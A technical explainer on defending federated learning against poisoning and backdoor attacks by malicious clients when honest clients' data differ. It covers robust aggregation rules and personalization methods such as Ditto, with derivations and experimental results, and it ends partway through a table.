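# Personalized and clustered federated learning as a defense against malicious clients when honest clients differ

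## Why a single shared model is hard to defend when honest clients differ

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. The parties, or clients, can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each one trains on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines what it receives. The term comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google. They wanted to improve phone keyboards and photo apps without collecting what people type and photograph. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of attacks on federated learning systems, Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalizing Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for rating the credit of small businesses.

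The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check how a client produced what it sent, and a hostile client can exploit that. Most defenses try to protect the one model that all clients share. Personalized federated learning instead gives each client its own model, which still draws on the others' training, and clustered federated learning trains one model per group of similar clients. Both approaches address the poor fit of a single model to clients whose data differ. They also matter for security, because those differences also make a single model hard to protect.

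### One round of training, and what an attacker can do to it

Federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, runs in rounds. The server sends the current global model, a single set of parameters meant for all clients, to a random fraction of them. Each chosen client makes several passes over its own examples, adjusting the parameters to reduce the model's error on those examples, and returns the adjusted model. The server averages the returned models, weighting each in proportion to the client's number of examples, and the average becomes the global model for the next round. A client's update is the change it makes to the model it received.

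Honest clients send different updates because their data differ. One person's messages and photographs are a poor sample of everyone's, and McMahan and colleagues counted this among the defining features of federated learning. It is usually called heterogeneity.

In the threat model of *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), an adversarial client can ignore the procedure and send any numbers, collude with other adversarial clients, and even know the state of the honest ones. Researchers call such clients Byzantine, after a classic computer science problem about generals who cannot trust one another's messages. Of the n clients, f are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. Real attackers usually have less access, but a defense that holds in the worst case also holds against them.

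Plain averaging offers no protection. If nine clients send 0 and the tenth sends 1,000, the average is 100. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that no rule that combines the updates linearly tolerates even one Byzantine client.

Attackers have two main aims. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy or stops training from converging. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy largely intact but makes the model give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger is present, as when a sticker on a stop sign leads a car's vision system to report a speed limit. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the chosen answer. In an early demonstration, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), training on backdoor examples alone achieved little, because averaging diluted the attacker's contribution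 and the backdoor soon faded. A stronger attack gave the global model high accuracy on the backdoor task after a single round. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a simple backdoor planted through training data still had an attack success rate of about 74%, averaged over the defenses tested.

### Robust aggregation and the coefficient κ

The standard response is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the effect of a minority of bad updates. Suppose five clients send 1, 2, 3, 5 and 100, and the last is an attacker. The average is 22.2, but the median is 3, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 3.33. Both robust results are close to 2.75, the average of the four honest updates. A real update has millions of coordinates, and the server applies the rule to each separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives error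 rates for training with both rules and shows that the trimmed mean's rate is about as good as any method can achieve.

To compare rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a robustness coefficient, κ. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and for every set S of n − f clients,

$$\left\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\right\|^2 ,$$

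where x̄ with subscript S is the average over that set. The inequality has to hold for every such set because any of them might be the honest one. On the left is the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average. On the right is κ times the spread of the honest updates around that average. Nothing in the definition restricts what the attackers send. If the honest clients all agree, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return their common update exactly. As they drift apart, the permitted error grows with them.

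No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is roughly f/n when attackers are a small share of clients. The trimmed mean reaches that order, but the median does not. For example, if 50 honest clients send −1 and 50 send +1, their average is 0 and their spread is 1. A single attacker who sends +1 then moves the median to +1. The squared error equals the honest spread, so κ is at least 1 with one attacker among 101 clients, and adding more honest clients in the same proportions would not help.

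Three other defenses recur in this literature:

- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, discards all the updates except the one that lies closest to its nearest neighbors.
- Clipping shortens any update that is too long, or too far from a reference point such as the previous round's aggregate.
- Nearest-neighbor mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, itself included, and then hands the results to another rule.

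Mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with coefficient at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). With one attacker per hundred clients, this lowers the proven bound on the median's coefficient from about 4.1 to about 0.4. With one attacker per ten clients, the formula gives no improvement, although mixing may still help in practice.

Researchers test these defenses against attacks such as sign flipping, which sends the reverse of an honest update. ALIE, short for *A Little Is Enough* (2019), makes small changes to many parameters and keeps them within the natural variation of honest updates. Mimic, from Karimireddy and colleagues, copies one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much weight.

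### When an honest client looks like an attacker

All these rules treat updates that differ from the rest as suspect. This is reasonable when honest clients hold similar data, but when their data differ, some honest clients also send updates that differ from the rest.

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter. Six honest clients hold common data and send an update of 0. Two honest clients hold rare data, perhaps messages in a regional dialect, and send 1. Two attackers also send 1. The server should apply the average over the eight honest clients, 2/8 = 0.25, but it receives six 0s and four 1s. A rule that uses only these ten numbers cannot distinguish the dialect speakers from the attackers. The median is 0, which removes the influence of both groups. The plain average is 0.4, which includes the attackers' updates at full weight. A trimmed mean that drops two values from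 each end gives 0.33.

The server could only guess that two of the four 1s are false and that the right answer is therefore 0.25. It would receive the same ten numbers if all four clients sending 1 were honest and the two attackers were among those sending 0, and then the right answer would be 4/8 = 0.5.

The lower bound on κ comes from a more extreme version of this example, with eight 0s and two 1s. If the 1s come from attackers, every honest client sends 0, and any rule with a finite κ must return 0. If the 1s come from honest clients with rare data and two of the 0s come from attackers, the right answer is 0.25, but the rule still returns 0 because its inputs are the same. Its squared error is 0.0625 against an honest spread of 0.1875. So κ is at least one third, which is f/(n − 2f) with f = 2 and n = 10.

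Experiments support this, even without an attacker. In 2020 Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits across 20 honest clients, with some digits much rarer than others. The median reached 97.7% accuracy when every client held a similar mix of digits but only 80.4% when the mixes differed, while plain averaging stayed at 98.8%. When 5 of 25 clients mounted the Mimic attack on clients with differing data, accuracy fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, against 92.7% with plain averaging, so both defenses reduced accuracy more than the attack itself did. A form of clipping reached 91.5%, but the clipping distance it needs depends on how far apart the honest updates are.

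Later rules narrowed the gap. In the 2023 experiments of Allouah and colleagues, 4 of 17 clients were adversarial and the honest clients' digits differed sharply. Under the worst of five attacks, the trimmed mean reached 27.5% accuracy and nearest-neighbor mixing raised that to 79.0%, still about 19 points below the 98.0% reached without attackers. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defenses, not including nearest-neighbor mixing, against 15 attacks and concluded that almost no robust defense exists for clients with differing data. In one of their digit-recognition setups, the median's average accuracy under untargeted attacks was 91.9% with similar data and 52.3% with differing data. The best performer there, FLTrust, fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%. In FLTrust, the server judges updates using its own small, clean dataset. This outside information lets it avoid the problem in the example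 above, but it helps a client with rare data only to the extent that the server's dataset covers such data.

### Why more data does not solve it

Longer training or more examples will not, in general, remove these errors from a single model. Let G² be a bound on how far honest gradients (the directions in which each client would move the model) spread around their average, and let the error be the squared size of the gradient that remains after training. Allouah and colleagues proved that training with a robust rule can leave an error of up to 4κG², however many rounds it runs. Karimireddy and colleagues had already shown that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G², so the best rules are about as good as a single model allows.

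Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, worked out where the error comes from when the model is a regression. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that vanishes with more data, their bound for linear regression after T rounds, with m fresh examples per client in each round, has the form

$$\text{error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\text{starting error}}{T} \;+\; \kappa\,\Gamma \;+\; \left(\kappa+\frac{1}{n-f}\right)\frac{\text{noise}}{m} ,$$

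where Γ is the average squared distance between the parameters that truly describe one honest client's data and those that describe another's. More rounds shrink the first term and more examples shrink the last. The middle term contains neither T nor m. With unlimited data every client would know its own parameters perfectly, and the single model would still be off by an amount that grows with κ times the differences between honest clients.

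Heterogeneity can also lower the fraction of attackers that training can survive below the usual limit of one half. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) considers honest gradients whose spread grows with the size of their average, at a rate B. In that case the limit falls to 1/(2 + B²), or one third when B is 1. Toso and colleagues found that in linear regression, enough data per client makes this growth negligible. More data can therefore raise the limit again, but it does not remove the error in the middle term.

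The one exception is when a single set of parameters fits every honest client's data perfectly. As training approaches those parameters, all honest gradients shrink to zero, so an attacker's update stands out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the optimum, provided the attackers are few enough, and argued that large neural networks often come close to this condition. The condition cannot hold when clients want different outputs for the same input, such as two people who finish the same sentence differently, unless the model also receives information that distinguishes them.

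### Training alone, and what lies between

In local-only training, each client fits a model to its own data and takes nothing from the server, so no other client can poison it. But the model is less accurate when data are scarce. For example, a client that estimates the average of some quantity from m examples with variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ²/m, which is 11.25 for a variance of 225 and 20 examples. If 500 honest clients drew from the same distribution and pooled their estimates with no attacker present, the error would be 500 times smaller. Averaging can also help neural networks. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from a common starting point on 600 examples each, the average of the two had a much lower loss on the full training set than either had alone.

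Local-only training is therefore the baseline to beat for any defense that keeps some collaboration. A client with plenty of data has no reason to take part if the defense gives it a worse model than it could train alone.

Five approaches fall between training a single shared model and having each client train alone. Ditto keeps a global model and lets each client train a personal one, with a penalty for moving away from the global parameters. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) has each client minimize a mixture of its own loss and the honest clients' average loss, with less weight on the average when there are more attackers or honest clients differ more. Clustered methods group similar clients and train one model per group, so that each client's updates mix mainly with those of similar clients. Another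 family of methods has the server compute a separate aggregate for every client, giving more weight to updates that seem useful to that client. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shares only the layers that turn an input into features, and each client fits the final, predicting layer on its own data.

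## Keeping a global model and letting each client depart from it

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) proposed *Ditto*, which ties each client's personal model to a global one, to ease a conflict between robustness and fairness. They measure robustness as the average test accuracy of honest clients when other clients attack, and they define fairness as accuracy that varies little from one honest client to the next.

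The two aims conflict when all clients share one model. To make accuracy more even, a server can give extra weight to clients for whom the model works badly. Some of these are honest clients with rare data, but a client with poisoned data also has a high loss, so it gains influence too. Robust rules, in contrast, can shut out honest clients with rare data, like the dialect speakers in the earlier example.

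Li and colleagues observed both effects on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client is one writer. With no attackers, the fairness method TERM was about as accurate as plain averaging (80.9% against 80.4%). When a fifth of the clients trained on random labels, TERM fell to 63.6% and plain averaging only to 77.3%. The robust rule Krum reached 71.7% with no attackers, and its accuracy varied more across clients.

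Li and colleagues attribute the conflict between fairness and robustness to differences in honest clients' data, since one model would serve all of them about equally well if their data were similar. They therefore argue that training a separate model for each client would improve both, even without a defense built for either purpose.

### Ditto's objective and training procedure

Let F_k(v) be the loss of a model v on client k's own data, and let w* be the global model. Client k looks for the personal model v_k that minimizes

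$$h_k(v_k)=F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda_D}{2}\left\|v_k-w^*\right\|^2 .$$

The parameter λ_D controls how strongly a client's personal model is pulled toward the global model. When λ_D is zero, the client trains alone, and as λ_D grows toward infinity, the personal model approaches the global one.

Clients do not wait for the global model to be finished. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The server sends the current global model w to a random subset of clients.
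2. Each chosen client copies w and trains the copy on its own data, as in federated averaging.
3. The client separately takes several steps on its personal model, each of the form v_k ← v_k − η(∇F_k(v_k) + λ_D(v_k − w)), where η is the step size. The gradient ∇F_k lowers the loss on the client's own data, and the term with λ_D pulls the model back toward w.
4. The client sends the server only the change in its copy of the global model. It stores the personal model until the server next selects it.
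5. The server combines the changes and updates w.

The personal models never influence the global one, so the server can use any aggregation rule in the last step, and clients send no more than they would in federated averaging. Li and colleagues also proved that the personal models converge at the same rate as the global model when the losses are smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). But personalization does not protect the global model from attack.

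A client could instead wait for the final global model and then minimize h_k once, starting from that model, which is a form of fine-tuning. With strongly convex losses, both procedures arrive at the same personal model, but with neural networks the results can differ. Li and colleagues compared them when 20% of clients mounted a model-replacement attack, in which attackers scale up their updates until these dominate the average. Joint training gave higher accuracy, even against the best of several fine-tuning lengths.

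Their explanation is that the global model improves at first and is gradually corrupted. A client that trains alongside it benefits from the early rounds, while a client that fine-tunes afterwards starts from the corrupted model. Stopping global training early and then fine-tuning could also work, but in practice it was hard to know when to stop because the training loss and validation accuracy came from all clients, including the attackers.

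How much the joint procedure helps depends on the data. Li and colleagues also tested plain fine-tuning, which has no penalty. When 20% of clients carried out model replacement, fine-tuning reached 65.5% accuracy on FEMNIST, against 65.0% for Ditto with its best pull strength. On a version of FEMNIST in which each client held only five kinds of character, fine-tuning reached 75.1% and Ditto 88.8%.

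### How much of an attack reaches a personal model

Because Ditto does nothing to stop an attack on the global model, a client's protection depends on how much of the damage the penalty passes on. With a quadratic loss this has an exact answer. Suppose F_k(v) = ½‖v − u_k‖², where u_k is the model the client would reach by training alone. At the minimum of h_k the gradient is zero:

$$(v_k-u_k)+\lambda_D(v_k-w)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v_k=\frac{u_k+\lambda_D\,w}{1+\lambda_D}.$$

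The personal model is a weighted average of the local model and the global model. If attackers shift the global model by a distance B, the personal model moves by

$$\frac{\lambda_D}{1+\lambda_D}\,B .$$

With λ_D = 1, half of the shift gets through. With λ_D = 0.1, one eleventh does, or about 9%.

This reduces the attack's effect but does not bound it. When the server uses plain averaging, a single attacker can make the global shift B as large as it likes. If B is 1,000, the personal model moves by 500 when λ_D is 1 and by about 91 when λ_D is 0.1. An attacker facing the weaker pull can do the same damage by making B 5.5 times as large. Clients could respond by lowering λ_D as B grows, but they would end up training alone.

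A robust aggregation rule supplies the missing limit. In the same example, suppose the server combines the clients' local models u_k with a rule whose robustness coefficient is κ, and let S be the average squared distance of the honest local models from their mean. The rule guarantees B² ≤ κS, so the personal model moves by at most

$$\frac{\lambda_D}{1+\lambda_D}\sqrt{\kappa S}.$$

If κ is 0.25 and S is 4, the robust rule limits the global model's error to at most 1, whatever the attackers send. With λ_D = 1, personalization limits the resulting shift in the personal model to at most 0.5.

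The fraction that gets through also depends on how strongly the client's own data determine a parameter. If the loss has curvature a in some direction, the fraction is λ_D/(a + λ_D). In linear regression, a is small for features that hardly vary in the client's data. With λ_D = 0.1, 9% of the shift gets through in a direction with curvature 1, but 91% gets through in a direction with curvature 0.01. A client is most exposed to the shift where its own data are least informative, which is also where it has most to gain from other clients. A client's model can therefore be accurate on its ordinary data and still contain a backdoor, an attack that Li and colleagues left to future work.

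### The best pull strength in a simple problem

Li and colleagues worked out the best λ_D for a problem in which each client estimates one number. The true number of each honest client comes from a normal distribution with center θ and variance τ². A client has m measurements of its number, each with noise of variance σ². The numbers of adversarial clients come from a normal distribution with the same center θ and a larger variance τ_a². The server takes the plain average of all n clients' estimates, f of which are adversarial. The pull strength that minimizes an honest client's expected squared error is

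$$\lambda_D^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{n}{\,n\tau^2+\dfrac{f}{n-1}\left(\tau_a^2-\tau^2\right)} .$$

Without attackers, the best strength of the pull toward the global model reduces to σ²/(mτ²), the noise in a client's own estimate divided by the variance between clients. A client should therefore rely less on the global model when it has more data or when clients differ more, and less still when there are attackers.

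With 100 clients, σ²/m = 1, τ² = 1 and no attackers, the best λ_D is 1. If 20 of the clients are attackers with variance 100, the best λ_D falls to 100/(100 + 20), or about 0.83. An honest client's expected squared error rises only from 0.505 to 0.55, compared with 1 for a client that trains alone.

If the honest clients were identical (τ² = 0), the global model would be best without attackers, but with the same 20 attackers the best λ_D would be about 5. Some personalization therefore helps even when honest clients do not differ. Li and colleagues also proved that no value of λ_D makes the error more even across honest clients than λ_D* does, so the same setting serves both fairness and robustness in this problem. They extended the results to linear regression in which the clients' features have the same scale and are uncorrelated.

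The attackers in this theorem are mild, however, because the numbers they send scatter around the honest center and their errors largely cancel in the average. Each number typically lies 10 units from the center, but the 20 attackers together typically move the average of 100 clients by only about 0.45.

The theorem thus does not cover colluders who all push in one direction. If the same 20 attackers all report the center plus 10, they move the average by 2. With λ_D at 0.83, an honest client's expected squared error is then about 1.33, which is worse than training alone. The best pull against this attack would be about 0.2, which gives an error of 0.84. Colluders who reported more extreme numbers would drive the best pull toward zero.

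The formula also requires knowing how many attackers there are and how widely they scatter, which a real client doesn't know. It also assumes that the server uses a plain average. λ_D* gives the best combination of a client's own estimate and the average of everyone else's, but a server that used a median could give clients something better to combine with their own estimates.

*Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees* (2024) extends the theory, but only for honest clients. It shows how the strength of such a penalty determines the accuracy of personal models when losses are smooth and strongly convex, and proves that these models achieve the best possible error rate.

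### Results against the global model and robust baselines

Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on FEMNIST, with 205 writers and 62 kinds of character, and on Fashion MNIST, with clothing images split among 500 clients so that each held five of the ten classes. Ditto's server used plain averaging, and clients chose λ_D from short lists, mostly using their own validation data.

The adversarial clients used one of three untargeted attacks: label poisoning, in which they trained on random labels; random updates, in which they sent random noise; or model replacement. For label poisoning and random updates, 20%, 50% or 80% of clients were adversarial. For model replacement, the shares were 10%, 20% or 50% on Fashion MNIST and 10%, 15% or 20% on FEMNIST.

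The table gives the average test accuracy of honest clients, in percent, for some of these settings. Clipping here shortens each update to the median length in that round. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest.

| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | Clipping | Multi-Krum | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, no attack | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.4 | 83.4 |
| FEMNIST, label poisoning, 20% | 77.3 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
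| FEMNIST, label poisoning, 80% | 57.4 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 67.2 |
| FEMNIST, random updates, 50% | 70.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| FEMNIST, model replacement, 10% | 51.7 | 79.5 | 52.9 | 68.5 |
| FEMNIST, model replacement, 20% | 36.4 | 6.1 | 56.1 | 61.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, no attack | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 94.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, label poisoning, 20% | 89.7 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Fashion MNIST, label poisoning, 80% | 75.3 | 75.3 | 79.3 | 90.7 |
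| Fashion MNIST, random updates, 50% | 88.2 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 93.0 |
| Fashion MNIST, model replacement, 20% | 55.1 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 90.2 |
| Fashion MNIST, model replacement, 50% | 27.5 | 47.7 | 82.3 | 87.3 |

Li and colleagues report that Ditto outperformed the strongest robust baseline by about 6 percentage points on average across all their datasets and attacks. Compared with TERM on clean data, Ditto reduced the variance of accuracy across clients by about 10% and raised average accuracy by 5 points.

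Not all of the 6 points come from resistance to attack. Ditto was already about 3 points ahead of plain averaging on both datasets when nobody attacked, because personal models fit the clients better. The gap without attackers was far larger in predicting tags for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, where Ditto reached 31.7% and plain averaging 15.5%. No robust rule did much better than plain averaging there. Ditto's lead also grew when half or more of the clients were adversarial. The guarantees of robust rules require an honest majority, so they don't hold in those settings, but a Ditto client can still fall back on its own data.

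Ditto did worst relative to the better robust rules under model replacement, the attack that makes the global shift B large. Against this attack, keeping the global model intact protected clients better than tying personal models to a corrupted one. With 10% of FEMNIST clients attacking, clipping alone beat Ditto by 11 points. The difference was larger on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the median kept between 87% and 89% accuracy with 10% to 20% of clients attacking, while Ditto had about 69%.

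The same effect appears when the pull strength, λ_D, is fixed. With λ_D at 0.1, 1 and 2, Ditto's accuracy on Fashion MNIST was 92.9%, 94.6% and 94.5% without attackers, and 87.3%, 74.0% and 60.6% when half the clients mounted model replacement attacks. A stronger pull made the attack more damaging, as the derivation for quadratic losses predicts. The weakest pull did about as well as training alone.

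Li and colleagues also combined Ditto with robust rules at the server. On FEMNIST, with 10% of clients carrying out model replacement attacks, adding clipping raised Ditto's accuracy from about 69% to 81.3%, slightly above the 79.5% for clipping alone. With 20% of clients attacking, clipping alone fell to 6.1%, but Ditto with clipping reached 67.2%, compared with 65.0% for Ditto alone. Clients could therefore still use their personal models when the robust rule failed.

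Combining Ditto with a robust rule did not always help. When 80% of clients poisoned their labels, clipping lowered Ditto's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.5%. On CelebA, Li and colleagues paired Ditto with multi-Krum, which had failed on its own under model replacement. Under that attack, the pairing gained only one to two points and stayed far below the median. So a robust rule improves on personalization alone mainly when it protects the global model from the attack.

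### Related schemes and later changes

Other methods that tie a personal model to a global one pass on attacks in much the same way. APFL (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, 2020) mixes a local and a global model directly, and its theory gives the best mixing weight for honest clients. If the global model has weight 0.3, 30% of any shift in it reaches the client's personal model.

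pFedMe, from *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes* (2020), uses the same squared penalty as Ditto but fits the global and personal models together. *Federated Asymptotics* (2021) writes its objective as

$$\min_{w,\,v_1,\dots,v_n}\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k\left(F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda_D}{2}\left\|v_k-w\right\|^2\right),$$

where p_k is the weight of client k. The best w for given personal models is their weighted average, so the global model now depends on the personal ones, and one attacker can drag that average anywhere. With the simple quadratic loss used above and equal weights, pFedMe and Ditto have exactly the same solution. *Federated Asymptotics* also notes that pFedMe can need careful tuning to converge at all.

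These similarities suggest that other personalization methods also resist weak attacks. When half the FEMNIST clients poisoned their labels, Li and colleagues measured accuracies of 76.7% for Ditto, 75.0% for APFL and 73.4% for plain fine-tuning, against 72.7% for the global model.

One way to bound an attack is to change the penalty. The force of a squared penalty grows with distance, so a global model that is far away pulls hard. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, use the plain distance instead:

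$$F_k(v_k)+\lambda_1\left\|v_k-w\right\| .$$

The plain-distance penalty pulls a client's personal estimate toward the center with the same force at any distance. When each client estimates an average, Duan and Wang proved that the personal estimate is never more than λ₁ from the client's own local estimate, wherever the center is. If a client's local estimate is 10 and attackers have moved the center to 1,000, Ditto with λ_D = 1 gives a personal estimate of 505, while the plain-distance penalty with λ₁ = 2 gives 12.

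The new penalty also protects the center, which becomes a robust estimate that limits the influence of outlying clients. For measurements with variance 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Duan and Wang bound an honest client's error by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}+\min\left\{r,\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right\}+\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

where r is the largest distance between an honest client's true value and a common center. The f contaminated clients may hold any data whatever, so they can also collude.

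The term 1/√(mn) is the error of pooling everyone's data when nobody attacks and all clients agree. Heterogeneity adds at most 1/√m, the error of training alone, and the attackers add only a fraction f/n of that. All three terms shrink as clients gather more data, whereas the error of a single shared model does not vanish when honest clients differ.

The recommended λ₁ depends on the amount of data and the number of clients, but not on f or r. Unlike Ditto's formula, it does not require clients to know how many attackers there are. However, the guarantee comes from statistical estimation and does not automatically apply to neural networks.

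Earlier federated learning methods used similar penalties. *RSA* (2018) ties each client's model to the server's with a penalty on the unsquared distance, so an extreme message from an attacker moves the server's model no further than a moderate one. *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (Kundu, Wynter and colleagues, 2020) presents Fed+, which lets the server use a median instead of the average. One version uses the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' models. In that version, the pull on a personal model also stops growing beyond a set distance.

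Kundu and colleagues tested Fed+ on handwritten digits with 50 clients, a fifth of whom had photographic negatives of the images. The geometric-median version reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the plain-averaging version, 85.5% for pFedMe and 81.3% for APFL. A version that took the median of each coordinate reached only 79.4%, so a robust rule does not always improve accuracy. Because the clients with negatives were honest, the experiment shows tolerance of unusual data more than resistance to attack.

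They also criticized Ditto's two-level design, arguing that the overall problem can be non-convex even when every client's loss is convex, and that one could solve it in two separate phases. In Li and colleagues' experiments with neural networks under attack, however, joint training did better than fine-tuning afterwards, which is a reason not to separate the phases.

Other work has kept Ditto's squared penalty and protected the server instead. *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Lan, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) describes PRoBit+, in which each client sends one bit per parameter. If its update to a parameter is x, the client sends +1 with probability (b + x)/(2b) and −1 otherwise, where b is a limit that no honest update exceeds. The server averages the bits and multiplies by b, which on average recovers the mean update.

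An attacker can send only +1 or −1, like every other client. Lan and colleagues proved that if a share β of clients are adversarial, they can shift the expected aggregate by at most 2βb per parameter in a round, or 0.2b when 10% of clients are attackers. The limit b has to cover the largest honest update, so the guarantee weakens as honest clients differ more. Their bound on the final error also includes a term proportional to β that more rounds do not remove. On Fashion MNIST and the image dataset CIFAR-10, PRoBit+ was more accurate under attack than earlier one-bit methods.

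Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, using a different kind of personalization in which clients share feature layers and keep their final layers private. Personalization alone did not stop a backdoor, but combining it with Krum did and only slightly reduced accuracy.

Allouah and colleagues dropped the assumption that attackers scatter around the honest center and derived how much to reduce collaboration when adversarial clients can send anything.

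## Limiting how much each client relies on the others

Allouah and colleagues argued in 2024 that personalization protects honest clients from attack only if each client relies less on the others as the number of attackers grows and honest clients' data become more varied. A client with plenty of data, or with data unlike everyone else's, may do best to train alone. They studied a form of personalization with one adjustable quantity, the collaboration level λ, and proved two error bounds that show how to set λ.

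### The interpolated objective and its algorithm

Let 𝓛ᵢ(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on client i's own m examples, and let 𝓛_C(θ) be the average of all the honest clients' losses. Client i looks for the model that minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C(\theta),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1 .$$

The client trains alone at λ = 0, while at λ = 1 every honest client solves the same problem, which gives a single global model. For values in between, a client learns from everyone's data but gives its own examples extra weight. With 100 honest clients and λ = 0.5, each of its own examples counts 101 times as much as an example from another client.

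Ditto pulls a client's parameters toward the global ones, whereas this objective mixes the losses. The two methods are equivalent when clients estimate an average, with λ = λ_D/(1 + λ_D), where λ_D is the strength of Ditto's pull. Earlier researchers studied the same mixture under the name data interpolation but did not consider attackers.

No client can compute 𝓛_C, because no client knows who is honest. Each one therefore estimates the gradient of 𝓛_C with a robust aggregation rule. In every round:

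1. Client i sends its current model θᵢ to all the other clients.
2. Each of them returns the gradient of its own loss at θᵢ. Adversarial clients can return anything.
3. Client i computes its own gradient gᵢ and combines all n gradients with the robust rule into an estimate Rᵢ.
4. It updates its model by θᵢ ← θᵢ − η((1 − λ)gᵢ + λRᵢ), where η is the step size, and moves the result back into the allowed range of parameters if it has left it.

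The client's own gradient enters the step directly, so attackers can distort only the part with weight λ. If the spread of the honest gradients is at most G², a rule with robustness coefficient κ keeps the squared error of Rᵢ below κG². The squared error of the whole mixture is then below λ²κG², so halving λ cuts this bound to a quarter.

The procedure requires a lot of communication, because every client in effect runs its own federated training with all the others as helpers. Twenty clients exchange 380 gradients per round, compared with 20 updates in federated averaging. The network in the MNIST experiment described below has about 4.3 million parameters, so this amounts to about 1.6 billion gradient values per round. Adversarial clients also receive every honest client's personal model, which Ditto would have kept on the client's device. Allouah and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm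 communicates inefficiently. They used it to study how much clients can usefully learn from one another, and left more efficient versions to future work.

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) addresses a similar scaling problem in networks without a server. Each participant fetches models from a small random set of peers, whose size only has to grow with log n. The total number of messages then grows as n log n instead of n². A small sample can by chance contain a larger share of attackers than the whole network, so the robust rule has to tolerate more of them. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 20% adversarial participants, the method was about as accurate as robust methods in which all participants communicate with each other. However, it trains toward one shared objective, and its participants exchange models. The interpolated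 algorithm needs gradients that other clients compute at each client's own parameters, so the reduction does not carry over directly.

### The best λ when clients estimate an average

The first theorem of Allouah and colleagues concerns a problem simple enough to solve by hand. Each honest client wants the true mean of its own data and has m examples with variance σ². It combines its local average ŷᵢ with a robust aggregate of everyone's averages:

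$$y_i^{\lambda}=(1-\lambda)\,\hat y_i+\lambda\,F(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n).$$

Let dᵢ be the distance between client i's true mean and the average of the honest clients' true means, and let τ² be the variance of those true means. For a large number of honest clients, the bound on the expected squared error is

$$3\left[(1-\lambda)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\lambda^2\kappa\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\lambda^2 d_i^2+\lambda^2\kappa\tau^2\right].$$

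The first term is the noise in the client's own estimate, which matters less as the client relies more on the others. The second comes from attackers who exploit noise in the honest estimates. Even if all honest clients had the same true mean, their averages would scatter because each has only m examples, and the rule's squared error can be as large as κ times that scatter. The third term is the error from relying on an average that differs from this client's true mean, which remains even without attackers. The fourth is the further damage that attackers can do because honest clients differ. More examples per client shrink only the first two terms.

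The value of λ that minimizes the bound is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2/m}{(1+\kappa)\,\sigma^2/m+d_i^2+\kappa\tau^2}.$$

At this λ the bound equals 3(1 − λ\*)σ²/m, so λ\* is also the fraction by which collaboration lowers the bound compared with training alone.

In their simulations, Allouah and colleagues used 600 clients, 100 of them adversarial. Each client had 20 examples with a standard deviation of 15, and the honest clients' true means had a standard deviation of 2. These are the numbers from the earlier example of training alone, where a client's own estimate has an expected squared error of 11.25. They set κ to the smallest value any rule can have, f/(n − 2f), which is 0.25 here. For a client at a typical distance from the honest average (dᵢ² = 4),

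$$\lambda^*=\frac{11.25}{1.25\times 11.25+4+0.25\times 4}\approx 0.59 .$$

Changing one condition at a time gives the following values.

| Condition | Best λ |
|---|---|
| Default setting | 0.59 |
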